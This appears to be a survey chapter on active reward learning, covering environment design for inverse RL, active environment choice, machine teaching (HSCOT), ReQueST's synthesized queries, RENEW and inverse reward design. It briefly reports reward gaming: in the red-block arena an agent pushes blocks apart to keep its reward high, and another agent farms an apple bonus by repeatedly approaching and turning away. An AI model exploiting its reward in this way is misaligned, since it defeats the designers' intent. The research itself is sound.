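Sometimes the learner can't place the person in the state it is unsure about, but it can change the world around her. If everyone must begin at A, a designer could open a passage from A to T. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the transition function T from a set of possible ones (this T is unrelated to the cell on the map). It picks the environment where its current beliefs serve it worst:

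max over T of [ min over π of E_R ( V⋆(R, T) − V^π(R, T) ) ].

The inner part is the average regret of the best policy available without further information, which equals the average amount the agent would gain from learning the whole reward. On the map, if H1 has a probability of 0.1, an environment that begins at B scores 0.8 and one that begins at A scores 0. The 0.8 is also the value of a correct label for T in the previous section. A demonstration from a person who sometimes errs would be worth only 0.59, so the score measures how much the agent loses on average by not knowing the reward, rather than how much the person's behaviour there would reveal.

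If the score falls to zero for every environment on the list, the average of the posterior leads to an optimal policy in all of them, but not necessarily in environments left off the list.

In the first experiment, the expert had to reach one of three goal squares in a maze and avoid lava. The learner could move the obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and it saw two demonstrations in each maze. In a fixed maze the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never identified the other two. After three mazes it chose itself, the learner had identified all three goals and the strips of lava, while three random mazes did not reveal all the goals.

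For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues combine the idea with AIRL. They fit one shared reward to all the demonstrations, with a separate shaping term for each environment. They also fit a rough reward to each environment's demonstrations alone. They then choose the environment where the shared reward does worst when judged by these separate rewards. They tested this on a continuous maze with movable walls and on three simulated robots whose bodies and gravity varied. Every method saw 50 demonstrations. The table gives scores in unseen test environments, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert.

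| Learned from | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using several environments helped on all three robots. Choosing them carefully helped in the maze and on Swimmer but not on the other two robots, where random choice scored slightly higher, though the difference was within the spread between runs. The copied policy scored highest by a wide margin on Swimmer, because the changes there hardly affected what the agent had to do.

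Adding demonstrations did not make up for a lack of variety in the environments. In the continuous maze, AIRL did not improve significantly with more demonstrations from a single environment. With chosen environments, the score rose steadily to about 65 after 25 demonstrations and then levelled off.

### Measuring what each environment can reveal

Villin and colleagues analyse the choice of environment more formally. Their learner chooses from a finite list of environments, which may differ in starting-state distribution as well as transitions. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and demonstrations in each environment reveal some combinations of the weights but not others. The *identifiable subspace* of an environment is the set of directions of weight change that affect the expert's behaviour there, with any component that has no effect removed.

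Suppose the map has two unknown weights, a penalty c for crossing T and a penalty k for each step. The person has no choice to make from A, so A reveals neither weight. From B, the long route is better than the short one by c − 2k. Her behaviour depends only on that combination, so she would act the same way if c rose by 2 and k by 1. A third start, where crossing T saved four steps, would reveal c − 4k. Together, B and the third start would determine both weights.

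Environments also differ in how quickly demonstrations reveal a direction, which Villin and colleagues measure by the curvature of the expert's best achievable value. If the step cost is again known and β = 1, the curvature at B with respect to the penalty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person crosses T. This is 0.105 under H2 and 0.0003 under H1, so measuring the penalty to the same precision takes about 300 times as many demonstrations if the penalty is really 10. Precision matters less in that case, because the agent will avoid T anyway.

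The method uses this curvature in two phases:

1. **Warm-up.** The learner goes through the list in turn, because curvature depends on the true reward and a poor early estimate could misjudge it badly.
2. **Active phase.** For each environment, the learner compares the information it would provide in each direction with the information gathered so far. It asks for a demonstration in the environment where this ratio is highest for some direction.

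After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the regret in the worst environment on the list is at most of the order of

d⋆ × d_U / (n × m),

ignoring logarithms. Here d_U is the number of directions that the whole list can reveal, and d⋆ is a similar number that also allows for noise in the demonstrations. The theorem assumes that the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and that m is not too large. Doubling the number of rounds then roughly halves the bound. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. If the learner simply went on taking turns, the analysis would give a bound that grows with the length of the list, so active choice has the better guarantee when there are more environments than directions to learn.

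For an environment outside the list, there is also the fixed bias described earlier, which choosing better among the listed environments doesn't reduce. If every start on the list is like A, the agent's regret at B can stay high forever, and the only remedy is to add a start like B.

### How much active choice saved

The clearest test used a list of 100 random mazes, each with 49 states, that shared a starting state and three goals of unknown value. Active choice did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking turns did after 100, so Villin and colleagues claim that it needs up to five times fewer demonstrations. But this result came from a version that skips the warm-up, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The full method used a third of its demonstrations for the warm-up and caught up after about 60. Villin and colleagues conclude that their proof requires a longer warm-up than necessary.

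The saving from active choice depended on the list of environments. On random MDPs with 20 states, active choice made no difference when every environment revealed the same things. When the environments were about equally different from one another, it chose each about equally often, much like taking turns. It helped most when the list was uneven, where it concentrated on environments whose rewards carried over well to the others and on the one least like the rest.

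After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested the results on 1,000 sets of dynamics that weren't on the list. The table shows the worst regret, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Equally different list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
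| Learned reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

With the first list, nearly all the improvement came from variety. With the uneven list, active choice cut the worst regret by about a third compared with taking turns. In both columns, the reward learned in a single environment did worse than a copied policy, which is hard to reconcile with the old argument that rewards transfer better than policies.

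The maze experiment also revealed a disagreement about unsolvable mazes. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider them a drawback of random choice, because an expert who can't reach a goal would reveal nothing. Villin and colleagues' method often chose them on purpose. Their simulated expert wanders at random when it can't reach a goal, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. This inference is correct for that expert, but a real person would probably stop and complain, or keep trying the same wall. A learner that interpreted this behaviour as indifference would be wrong.

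### A teacher who already knows the reward

Another way to judge a set of questions is to compare it with what a teacher who knew the true reward would choose to show. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies such a teacher, who wants to convey the reward with as few environments and as little feedback as possible.

Feedback from any single environment is limited in what it can reveal about the reward. Each piece of feedback is a judgment that one trajectory is at least as good as another, so it restricts the reward weights only through the difference between the two trajectories' features. If a second environment contains a feature difference that no combination of differences in the first can produce, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first and fails in the second. In the two-feature lawn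 example, starting at B adds such a difference through a cell that is planted but not green.

The HSCOT algorithm lists every restriction that feedback in the training environments could produce. It repeatedly adds the environment that contributes the most restrictions not yet covered, then chooses individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way. Experiments on 6 × 6 grids and on grids with lava compared HSCOT with an equal amount of feedback drawn at random from all the environments. In each case, 10 of 50 environments were set aside for testing. For every type of feedback, rewards taught with HSCOT had zero regret in the unseen 6 × 6 grids and almost none in the unseen lava grids. Random feedback led to higher regret throughout.

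With demonstrations, HSCOT used an average of 4.3 environments for the plain grids and 5.5 for the lava grids, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for random feedback. When the person could only press an emergency stop, HSCOT needed 12 lava grids, because a stop only provides a comparison between a trajectory and a halted version of it.

The study also compares types of feedback. With five pieces of feedback of each type, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, since each one ranks the chosen behaviour above many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did better, because they can rank trajectories that start in different places, or two bad trajectories, against each other. Some of the extra information this provides about the reward doesn't affect the agent's choices in the environment where the person gave the feedback, but it may matter in another.

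The HSCOT results suggest that a handful of well-chosen environments can be enough, at least when the teacher never makes a mistake. They are better read as a target for active querying than as a method for it, because a learner can't check its choices against a reward it doesn't know.

### What the methods take for granted

| Work | What the learner or teacher chooses | Demonstrator | Form of the reward | Largest test |
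|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-EIG | The starting state | Noisy, with known reliability | Any, over a finite set of states | 10 × 10 grid |
| Repeated IRL | The whole task, or nothing | Optimal | One number per state, or linear in known features | None |
| Environment design | The transitions | Noisy | Any in small mazes; a neural network elsewhere | Simulated robots |
| Villin and colleagues | Starts and transitions from a list | Noisy, with known reliability | Linear in known features | Mazes with 49 states |
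| HSCOT | Environments and feedback | Never errs and knows the reward | Linear in known features | Small grids |

All of these methods need a set of starts or environments to choose from. In the map example, someone has to realise that the agent might start at B before the learner can ask about it. Villin and colleagues' bias term describes what happens when the set leaves out an environment, but nobody can calculate it for an environment they haven't thought of.

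Knowing the features lets a learner infer the reward in many states from a few demonstrations. If the features are wrong, demonstrations from more starting states may not help. For example, a learner with no feature for "planted" can't represent a penalty that depends on it.

The results also depend on how well the demonstrator performs. Villin and colleagues extend their theorems to experts who don't match the assumed model by adding an error term proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. This term is small when the expert's lapses are small, but a person is likely to perform worst when placed in an unfamiliar starting state. The grid and maze experiments used computed policies as experts, so they don't show how much worse a person would do.

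Computation limits most of these methods to small problems. On the 10 × 10 grid, Bajgar and colleagues needed about five minutes per question to sample from the posterior on a single processor thread, while scoring the possible starts added almost no time. They tried a faster approximation but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing questions. Environment design with AIRL handles continuous states, but the number of policies it must train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

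Finally, someone has to set up the chosen starting state. Villin and colleagues have in mind cases where this is easy, such as moving an object on a laboratory bench or changing the road conditions in a driving simulator. Putting a robot down at B is just as easy. Having a person demonstrate from the middle of a skid on a real road is much harder, and the starting states that matter most for safety are often of that kind.

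## Asking for labels on hypothetical situations

If the learner has a model that can generate plausible situations, it can ask a person to label a situation without anyone having to create it. For example, it can show a car's owner an imagined skid and ask whether it is good or bad. Reddy and colleagues built a method on this idea called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". Its questions can begin in states where the agent never started during training.

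### How ReQueST composes a question

The learner first needs a model of the environment. An agent takes random actions in the training environment, with nobody labelling anything, and the learner fits a *generative model* to the recordings. The model gives each trajectory a likelihood:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

This is the trajectory formula from the first section without the policy, so it measures whether the events could happen, not whether anyone would choose them. If the states are images, the learner also trains an encoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an image.

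The person labels each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe, and an *ensemble* of four neural networks learns to predict her labels. All four train on the same data but start from different random weights. If p̄(c) is their average probability for label c, the learned reward for a step is

R̂ = Σ_c p̄(c) R_c,

where the designer chooses R_c, the reward that goes with each label. In one experiment, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step that the networks consider 80% likely to be neutral and 20% likely to be unsafe then has a learned reward of −2.

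Reddy and colleagues would ideally rank questions by value of information, but their learner doesn't know where the agent will be used. They substitute four simpler scores:

| Score | Formula for a trajectory τ | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | J_u = average over steps of ¼ Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) | Find steps on which the networks disagree |
| High reward | J₊ = sum of R̂ over the steps | Catch reward hacking before the agent runs |
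| Low reward | J₋ = −J₊ | Collect examples of danger |
| Novelty | J_n = average of −exp(−distance) | Reach states unlike any labelled so far |

In the first row, KL measures how far one network's probabilities pᵢ are from the average. In the last row, the distance is between the encodings of a state on τ and a state that already has a label, averaged over all such pairs.

Reddy and colleagues describe J_u as a form of uncertainty sampling, but it avoids the main weakness of that strategy. The average of the four KL terms equals H[p̄] − ¼ Σᵢ H[pᵢ], the formula for information gain with the four networks in place of the posterior. If two networks give crossing T a 90% chance of being unsafe and the other two give it 10%, J_u for that step is 0.53 bits. If all four give it 50%, J_u is 0, because no label could favour one network over another. But J_u is also 0 if all four are 99% sure that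 T is harmless, which can easily happen when they have all learned from the same labels near A. The novelty score can still lead to a question about T, because it doesn't depend on the networks' predictions.

A search for the highest score alone may produce images that nobody can interpret. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where λ is the weight on realism. This weight can work against new starting states, because p(s₀) describes the training starts. Suppose the generative model gives B a probability of 0.001, and the networks disagree about T as above but agree about everything else. In natural logarithms, the two-step route from B has a J_u of 0.18 and a realism term of −6.9λ, while the route from A scores about 0 on both. With λ = 0.01, the total for B is 0.11, so the learner asks about T. With λ = 0.1, the total is −0.51, and it asks about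 A. If the model gives B a probability of exactly 0, the learner can't ask about T with any positive λ.

The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Start with a few labelled demonstrations from the training environment, which need not be good ones.
2. For each of the four scores, search for the trajectory with the highest combination of score and realism.
3. Have the person label every step of these trajectories, then retrain the networks.
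4. Repeat until she is satisfied with what the reward model treats as best and worst.

In use, the agent plans with the same generative model. It predicts where possible sequences of actions would lead, adds up the learned rewards, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from wherever it ends up.

### Tests from new starting states

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks with simulated users, programs that labelled steps according to the true reward. They compared it with two methods limited to labels on behaviour in the training environment. The agent acted at random in one and pursued the current learned reward in the other.

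The clearest test of a new start was a navigation task in which a point moves around a square with sides of length 1. The goal is towards the lower left and a trap is in the upper right. The agent always started at (0, 0) in training and at (1, 1) in the test, so in the test it had to get round the trap to reach the goal. With either comparison method, the agent never succeeded from the new start, and it ended up in the trap 75% of the time. With ReQueST, it never entered the trap, and the reward model recognised every unsafe state in the test data.

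The comparison methods failed because they rarely encountered the trap. The point moves at most 0.01 per step and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so random moves typically take it no more than about 0.3 from its start. An agent that pursued the learned reward rarely reached the trap either. Unlike T on the map with two starts, this trap was reachable from the training start, so an agent that explored more widely could have found it.

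ReQueST's questions changed as the reward model improved. The demonstrations led up and to the right from the starting point to the goal, so the reward model at first predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. Its early high-reward questions were therefore in the upper right corner, where the user labelled them neutral. Later, the high-reward questions were concentrated inside the goal and the low-reward ones inside the trap, while the uncertainty questions were along the edges of both.

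The second task used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The starting state is a picture, and the agent's only action is to name the digit. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. A learner that asks only about training pictures never receives a label such as "3", so it can't learn to name the test digits. ReQueST could generate pictures of those digits, and it did far better.

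In Car Racing, a video game seen from above, driving onto a new patch of road is good and leaving the road is unsafe. ReQueST outperformed both comparison methods, mainly because those methods produced repetitive questions and seldom left the road. The starting states were the same in training and test, so the result is useful evidence about rare dangers but not about new starting states.

All the results come from three runs per method. When Reddy and colleagues tested the navigation and digit models from the training starting states instead, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. Some of its labels had gone to states that an agent starting there would rarely reach. In these two tasks, asking about hypothetical situations therefore helped only when the starting states changed.

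### Access to new states and the choice among them

ReQueST can ask about a wider range of states than the other two methods, and it also chooses its questions more carefully. To separate these advantages, Reddy and colleagues replaced the four scores with random draws from the generative model (random positions on the square, random digit images, and random driving). In navigation and MNIST, the reward model still learned from random draws, but more slowly than with the scores. In Car Racing, performance was clearly lower with random draws.

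In the two tasks where the starting states changed, being able to ask about hypothetical states made learning possible, and choosing which ones to ask about made it faster. How much faster would depend on how rare the important states are. If a trap covered 5% of the square, 45 random questions would have a 90% chance of hitting it. If it covered 0.1%, reaching the same chance would take about 2,300 questions. A designer with a good generator and a large, obvious hazard may not need the scores.

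The access itself came from different places in the three tasks:

| Task | Starts in the test | Source of the hypothetical states | Best realism weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | New | Any point on the square, with dynamics written by hand | 0 |
| MNIST | New | A model trained on pictures of all ten digits | Intermediate |
| Car Racing | Same as in training | Real starting frames, continued by a learned model | ∞ |

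In navigation, each question was a single jump from (0, 0) to a point of the learner's choice. An agent that moves 0.01 per step couldn't make such a jump, but λ = 0 allowed it. The simulated user judged only the landing point, so the learner could in effect ask whether any point on the map was in the trap. Reddy and colleagues intended the task as a sanity check and tried only the two extreme settings of λ. They expected the method to fail when questions had to obey the dynamics.

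The digit model had seen unlabelled pictures of 0 to 4, although the training environment never contained them. MNIST therefore tests what a learner can do with recordings from the new starts but no labels for them. That is a realistic position for many designers. Someone who expects the agent to start at B could leave a camera there for a week and ask the owner about the footage later. But if the generative model learned only from random walks that began at A, it would generate nothing resembling T, so neither random sampling nor a clever scoring rule could produce a query about it.

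Car Racing was the only task in which the learner composed sequences of images. When it also generated the starting image, the results were incomprehensible, even with a high λ. Reddy and colleagues therefore took each starting frame from a real recording and had the learner generate only what followed. None of the three tasks required ReQueST to generate both a realistic new starting image and a plausible sequence of events following it. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) also limited each ReQueST question to a single state in its comparison.

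Reddy and colleagues also removed the scores one at a time. In navigation, only removing the uncertainty score did any harm, so the high-reward score, which was meant to expose reward hacking, was not needed there. Removing the uncertainty score also hurt in MNIST, where the novelty score helped at first but later selected pictures nearly identical to old ones, which wasted labels. In Car Racing, the low-reward score mattered most, since few recordings showed the car off the road.

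### Real people in a 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent sees a simulated arena from a first-person viewpoint and has to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge. In another, the agent must not touch two red blocks.

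Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to look at everything and stay safe. These 160 person-hours produced about 15,000 recordings, which trained the generative model. The reward model took only 10 more hours. A contractor watched a short clip and sketched a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, instead of choosing among three labels. The first 500 clips showed random behaviour. For the other 200, the learner optimised the agent's actions for the highest or lowest predicted reward, so this version of ReQueST used only two of the four scores.

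About 94% of the human effort thus went into modelling the environment. The recordings contain no rewards, so a designer could reuse them for other tasks in the same environment.

In the arena without walls, the results were as follows:

| Agent | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer in training than standard reinforcement learning |
| Standard reinforcement learning, given the true reward | 3 | Over 900 in training, at best |
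| Random actions | 1 | In about half the test episodes |

All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by contractors as they explored. Rahtz and colleagues then deleted every recording that contained a fall and repeated the procedure, including the sketches. The new agent was about as safe as the old one. Contractors had marked the approach to the edge as bad, so the learner didn't need examples of anyone going over it. This works only when there are warning signs before the danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there are almost no intermediate states before the cup breaks.

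In the version with red blocks, the distance between the blocks determined the standard agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent, whose reward came from the sketches, could do the task.

The form of the contractors' answers made a large difference. When they gave the original three labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the learner had hardly any examples of success. The sketches also rewarded getting closer to an apple, which gave the learner something to learn from in many more clips.

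But the sketches created a new problem, because an agent rewarded for being near an apple has no reason to eat it. The experimenters added a programmed bonus for making a nearby apple disappear, which the program detected from a sudden drop in the predicted reward. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, then looked back and did it again.

The study doesn't test new starting states. The same rules placed the agent and the apples in the contractors' recordings and in the tests, and the agent always started in one of a few fixed places. The clips shown to the contractors also began with frames from real recordings. The version with red blocks suggests that new starts would have been difficult. The generative model generated blocks in arbitrary places unless the agent's first view included the real ones, so the experimenters let the agent start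 only where it would see them.

The model was slow as well as fallible. Planning one episode, about 15 seconds of play, took about 15 minutes on 50 machines.

### Letting the person choose the situations

A person who understands the task may find informative situations faster than an optimiser can. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), the computer composed comparison questions using a learned model. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues had the user create the situations instead. The user drives through a learned model of Car Racing with the arrow keys, occasionally leaving the road on purpose, then judges clips that the computer cuts from these drives.

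They compared driving inside the model directly with ReQueST, using the same three labels for both. ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to compute each 50-step clip. For its best model, the user would have waited about four hours for 75 clips, in addition to an hour and 42 minutes of labelling. Driving inside the model took her five minutes in total, and labelling for the best model from those drives took about an hour.

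The agent also earned a higher average return with the user's clips at every number of labels. The difference between the best models was only weakly significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.06 over ten test episodes. On one measure of diversity, the user's clips scored 25.6 and ReQueST's scored 14.4. These results come from one game and essentially one user, with a second person repeating part of the labelling. Still, they count against the assumption that choosing clips by computed scores must work better than having a person who knows the task choose them.

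A few regions of the game appeared in ReQueST's clips but not in the user's. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these are rare situations that the agent can probably neglect. That is reasonable if the agent keeps starting in the same place, but a new starting state can make a rare situation common. A user driving from A on the map would not come across T, however well she understood the task. Kazantzidis and colleagues also sensibly suggest having the user drive first, then running a round or two of ReQueST to look for what she missed.

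Once the user had spent about 20 minutes giving feedback, comparing pairs of clips produced a better agent than labelling single steps for the same amount of time. In the full method, she first says whether each clip is safe and gives a preference only if both are. The reward model treats a preference based on safety as stronger than any other. This made the car leave the road less often, but also drive somewhat more slowly.

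Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested some changes after training, but they give no figures for them. When the car started facing the other way, it could still drive the track in the opposite direction. This changes the starting state, but only in an easy way, because the road looks much the same in both directions. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both made the driving much worse. This was apparently because the reward model had learned to give grey a high reward and green a low one, a proxy much like greenness in the lawn example.

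### When the model imagines the wrong thing

The quality of an imagined situation depends on the model that generates it. In a study by Kazantzidis and colleagues, two people judged the same 600 pairs of clips, and both skipped 172 of them, often because the images were distorted or ambiguous. Skipping a bad clip does no direct damage. Clips that look fine but show events that couldn't happen are a more serious problem.

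Suppose a model of a maze wrongly lets the agent pass through a wall. In one clip the agent walks around the wall and reaches the goal in seven steps, and in another it passes through the wall and arrives in three. A person asked which clip does the task better may choose the shortcut, which teaches the reward model to favour behaviour that is possible only in the faulty model. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, instead ask her which clip is more physically realistic, and use her answer to repair the environment model. They use the Boltzmann model of her answers, but replace each clip's return with the log-likelihood that the environment model gives to its transitions. They then adjust the environment model to make her answers probable. She doesn't need to be an expert, because most people know that an agent can't pass through a wall.

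Their main experiment also tests how to choose starting states. Two versions of the method differed only in where the imagined clips began. One picked starts evenly from a pool, and the other favoured starts where an ensemble of models disagreed about what would happen next. Each version received 1,600 answers. The table shows the percentage of transitions that the model predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

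| Maze | Before any answers | Starts picked evenly | Starts picked by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Choosing the starts cut the remaining errors by about two thirds in the smallest maze and a quarter in the largest. With a budget of 100,000 answers, the two versions did equally well in mazes. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 answers about evenly picked starts made the model slightly worse, while the same number about chosen starts improved it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that the version with evenly picked starts overwrote things the model had already got right.

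A program that knew the true dynamics gave all the answers in these experiments, so the results don't show how well people would do. A model learning from scratch also needed about a million comparisons to match what it could learn from 1,000 recorded transitions. The pool of starts came from the recordings used to train the model, so selecting by disagreement could find the most uncertain of the known starts but couldn't find new ones.

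Robotics researchers have begun to use generated video to test finished policies. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) includes tests that alter the initial scene to provoke unsafe behaviour. *No Free Checker* (2026) explains that a person scores each video, and that the score is useful only if the real robot would have succeeded or failed in the same way. If the video shows a success where the real robot would have failed, even an accurate score of the video makes the policy look better than it is.

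Labels for a reward model have the same weakness. If the generative model draws T as paving, the lawn's owner will correctly label the picture harmless, and she will give the same label if asked again.

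## Asking people to choose between candidate rewards or goals

In ReQueST, a person grades situations. A designer who writes reward functions by hand also reveals something about what she wants each time she chooses one. A learning algorithm can treat that choice as the answer to a query and select which reward functions to show her next.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with a designer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards speed and penalises grass. Later the robot comes to lava, which she had not anticipated. If the robot takes her reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

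*Inverse reward design* (IRD) treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about the true reward. It assumes that she checked the robot's behaviour in the training environment, so she is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces there scores well under the true reward. If w̃ stands for the weights she wrote, w⋆ for the true weights and M̃ for the training environment, then

P(w̃ | w⋆, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w⋆ · φ(ξ)]).

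Here ξ is a trajectory the robot takes in M̃ when it follows w̃, φ(ξ) is its feature totals, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over the true weights.

On the map with the old lawn near A, suppose the designer writes a penalty of 10 for green cells and none for planted ones, sees the robot keep off the old lawn, and makes no further changes. A robot that takes this reward literally will cross T when it starts from B, because T is planted but not yet green. Under IRD, a true penalty of 10 for planted cells and none for green ones explains her choice equally well, since each route from A gets the same score under both rewards. Unless the prior favours one, the robot considers the two rewards equally likely.

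Computing the posterior takes a lot of computation because its normalising constant covers every reward that Alice might have written, and the robot has to plan for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of those rewards. In the other, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on the result. The second shortcut implies that, under this model, a written reward conveys about as much as demonstrations from the same starting states, so it leaves the reward in states unreachable from there just as uncertain.

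### Planning for the worst case

What IRD adds is caution. The robot samples weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and picks the trajectory whose worst score is highest:

ξ⋆ = argmax over ξ of [ min over i of wᵢ · φ(ξ) ].

If the sample contains both H1 and H2, the worst return from B is −2 for the short route and 6 for the long one, so the robot takes the long route. It does this even if H1 has a probability of only 1%, provided that H1 is in the sample, which happens 63% of the time with 100 draws.

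Unlike planning for the average, worst-case planning gives results that depend on what the robot measures each score against. If it measures both routes from B against the short one, the short route scores 0 under both hypotheses, and the long route scores +8 under H1 and −2 under H2. The long route has the lower worst score, so the robot takes the short route across T. If it measures them against the training behaviour instead, which is the route from A and is worth 7 under both hypotheses, the long route wins again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and found that the feature totals of the training behaviour worked best. Taking the worst case separately at each step also improved their results, since a single sampled reward then had to be pessimistic about only one kind of terrain at a time.

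*Inverse Reward Design* tests its method, IRD, on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In one version, lava had its own feature. In another, two sensors gave matching readings on all the training terrain, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The IRD robot reliably avoided the lava in both versions.

A harder version described each cell by 50 numbers, none of which stood for lava. IRD worked about as well as before when the experimenters fitted the written reward directly to those numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. Every method did much worse when the reward used a terrain classifier's output instead, because the classifier could easily mistake at least one lava cell for a target. No human designers took part in any of these tests.

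This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. A worst-case planner still goes around T even if T's reward might be 10 instead of −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and they expected the remedy to be asking the designer further questions.

### One reward per environment

Before asking anything cleverer, a learner can make the designer's ordinary job easier. Finding one reward that works in several environments often means fixing the behaviour in one and breaking it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. This is *independent reward design*. Each reward θ̃ᵢ counts as evidence from its own environment Mᵢ, and the learner multiplies the evidence together:

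P(θ | all the rewards) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ᵢ P(θ̃ᵢ | θ, Mᵢ).

It then plans for the average of this posterior.

Thirty people tried writing both separate rewards and a single reward for five grid maps, and another 60 tried both methods on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. They set the weights with sliders. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and the combined reward had 69.8% less regret in environments outside the training set. Part of that improvement could have come from treating the rewards as evidence, so Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single rewards. This reduced the single rewards' regret in the grid study, but the separate rewards still did better.

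In further studies on grids, the division helped most clearly when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types the trade-off was trivial, and with all five the designer had to balance every type at once anyway. With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, the time saved was no longer significant. People also worked faster on maps where many rewards produced the right route, but those maps revealed less about the reward.

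The experimenters showed participants the desired trajectory and asked for a reward that reproduced it. The studies therefore measure how well people can tune weights towards a known behaviour, but a designer also has to decide what behaviour they want.

### Asking about second-best options

Independent reward design still reveals only what is best in each training environment. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, illustrate what this leaves out with an agent that books flights. Alice wants a cheap flight, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, which is a flight with an overnight leg. Three flights that fit their description are:

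| Price | Layover? | Red-eye? | Total cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | yes | yes | 14 |
| $7 | no | yes | 10 |
| $8 | yes | no | 13 |

Alice first tells the agent to minimise the price, and it picks the $6 flight. She adds a penalty of 5 for a layover, the agent switches to the $7 flight, and she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten to account for red-eyes, because the right flight happened to be one.

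Even a learner that uses IRD can infer little about red-eyes from her reward. If r is the true penalty for a red-eye, the $7 flight is best whenever r is less than 6. The learner can conclude that r is below 6, but not whether it is 0 or 5. If the agent must later choose between a nonstop red-eye at $9 and a nonstop daytime flight at $11, it can't determine which is better.

*Active inverse reward design* (AIRD) gets the missing fact by limiting Alice's options. It offers her two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One would make the agent pick the $6 flight, and the other would make it pick the $8 flight. She wants neither flight but prefers the $8 one, so she picks the second reward function. With the known layover penalty included, the $6 flight totals 11 + r and the $8 flight totals 13, so r must be more than 2. The agent can now book the daytime flight at $11.

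Such questions can yield a lot of information. If a designer who never errs picks the best of 100 reward functions, her choice carries at most 6.6 bits. Comparing them two at a time could eventually reveal her complete ranking, which carries up to 525 bits. Some of that information would be about behaviour she never wants to see in training, but it may determine what the agent should do elsewhere.

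### Two forms of reward question

The flight question is a *discrete query*. Alice sees a small set of reward functions and picks the one that produces the behaviour she likes best in the training environment. The learner models her answer with the IRD formula, restricted to that set, and looks for the set with the highest expected information gain.

Mindermann and colleagues build the set greedily because a pool of 100 reward functions contains about 75 million sets of five, too many to search. They start with one reward function chosen at random, then repeatedly add the one that raises the information gain most, which takes at most about 500 evaluations. They also compute in advance how the agent would behave under each reward in the pool, so the learner doesn't have to plan while Alice waits.

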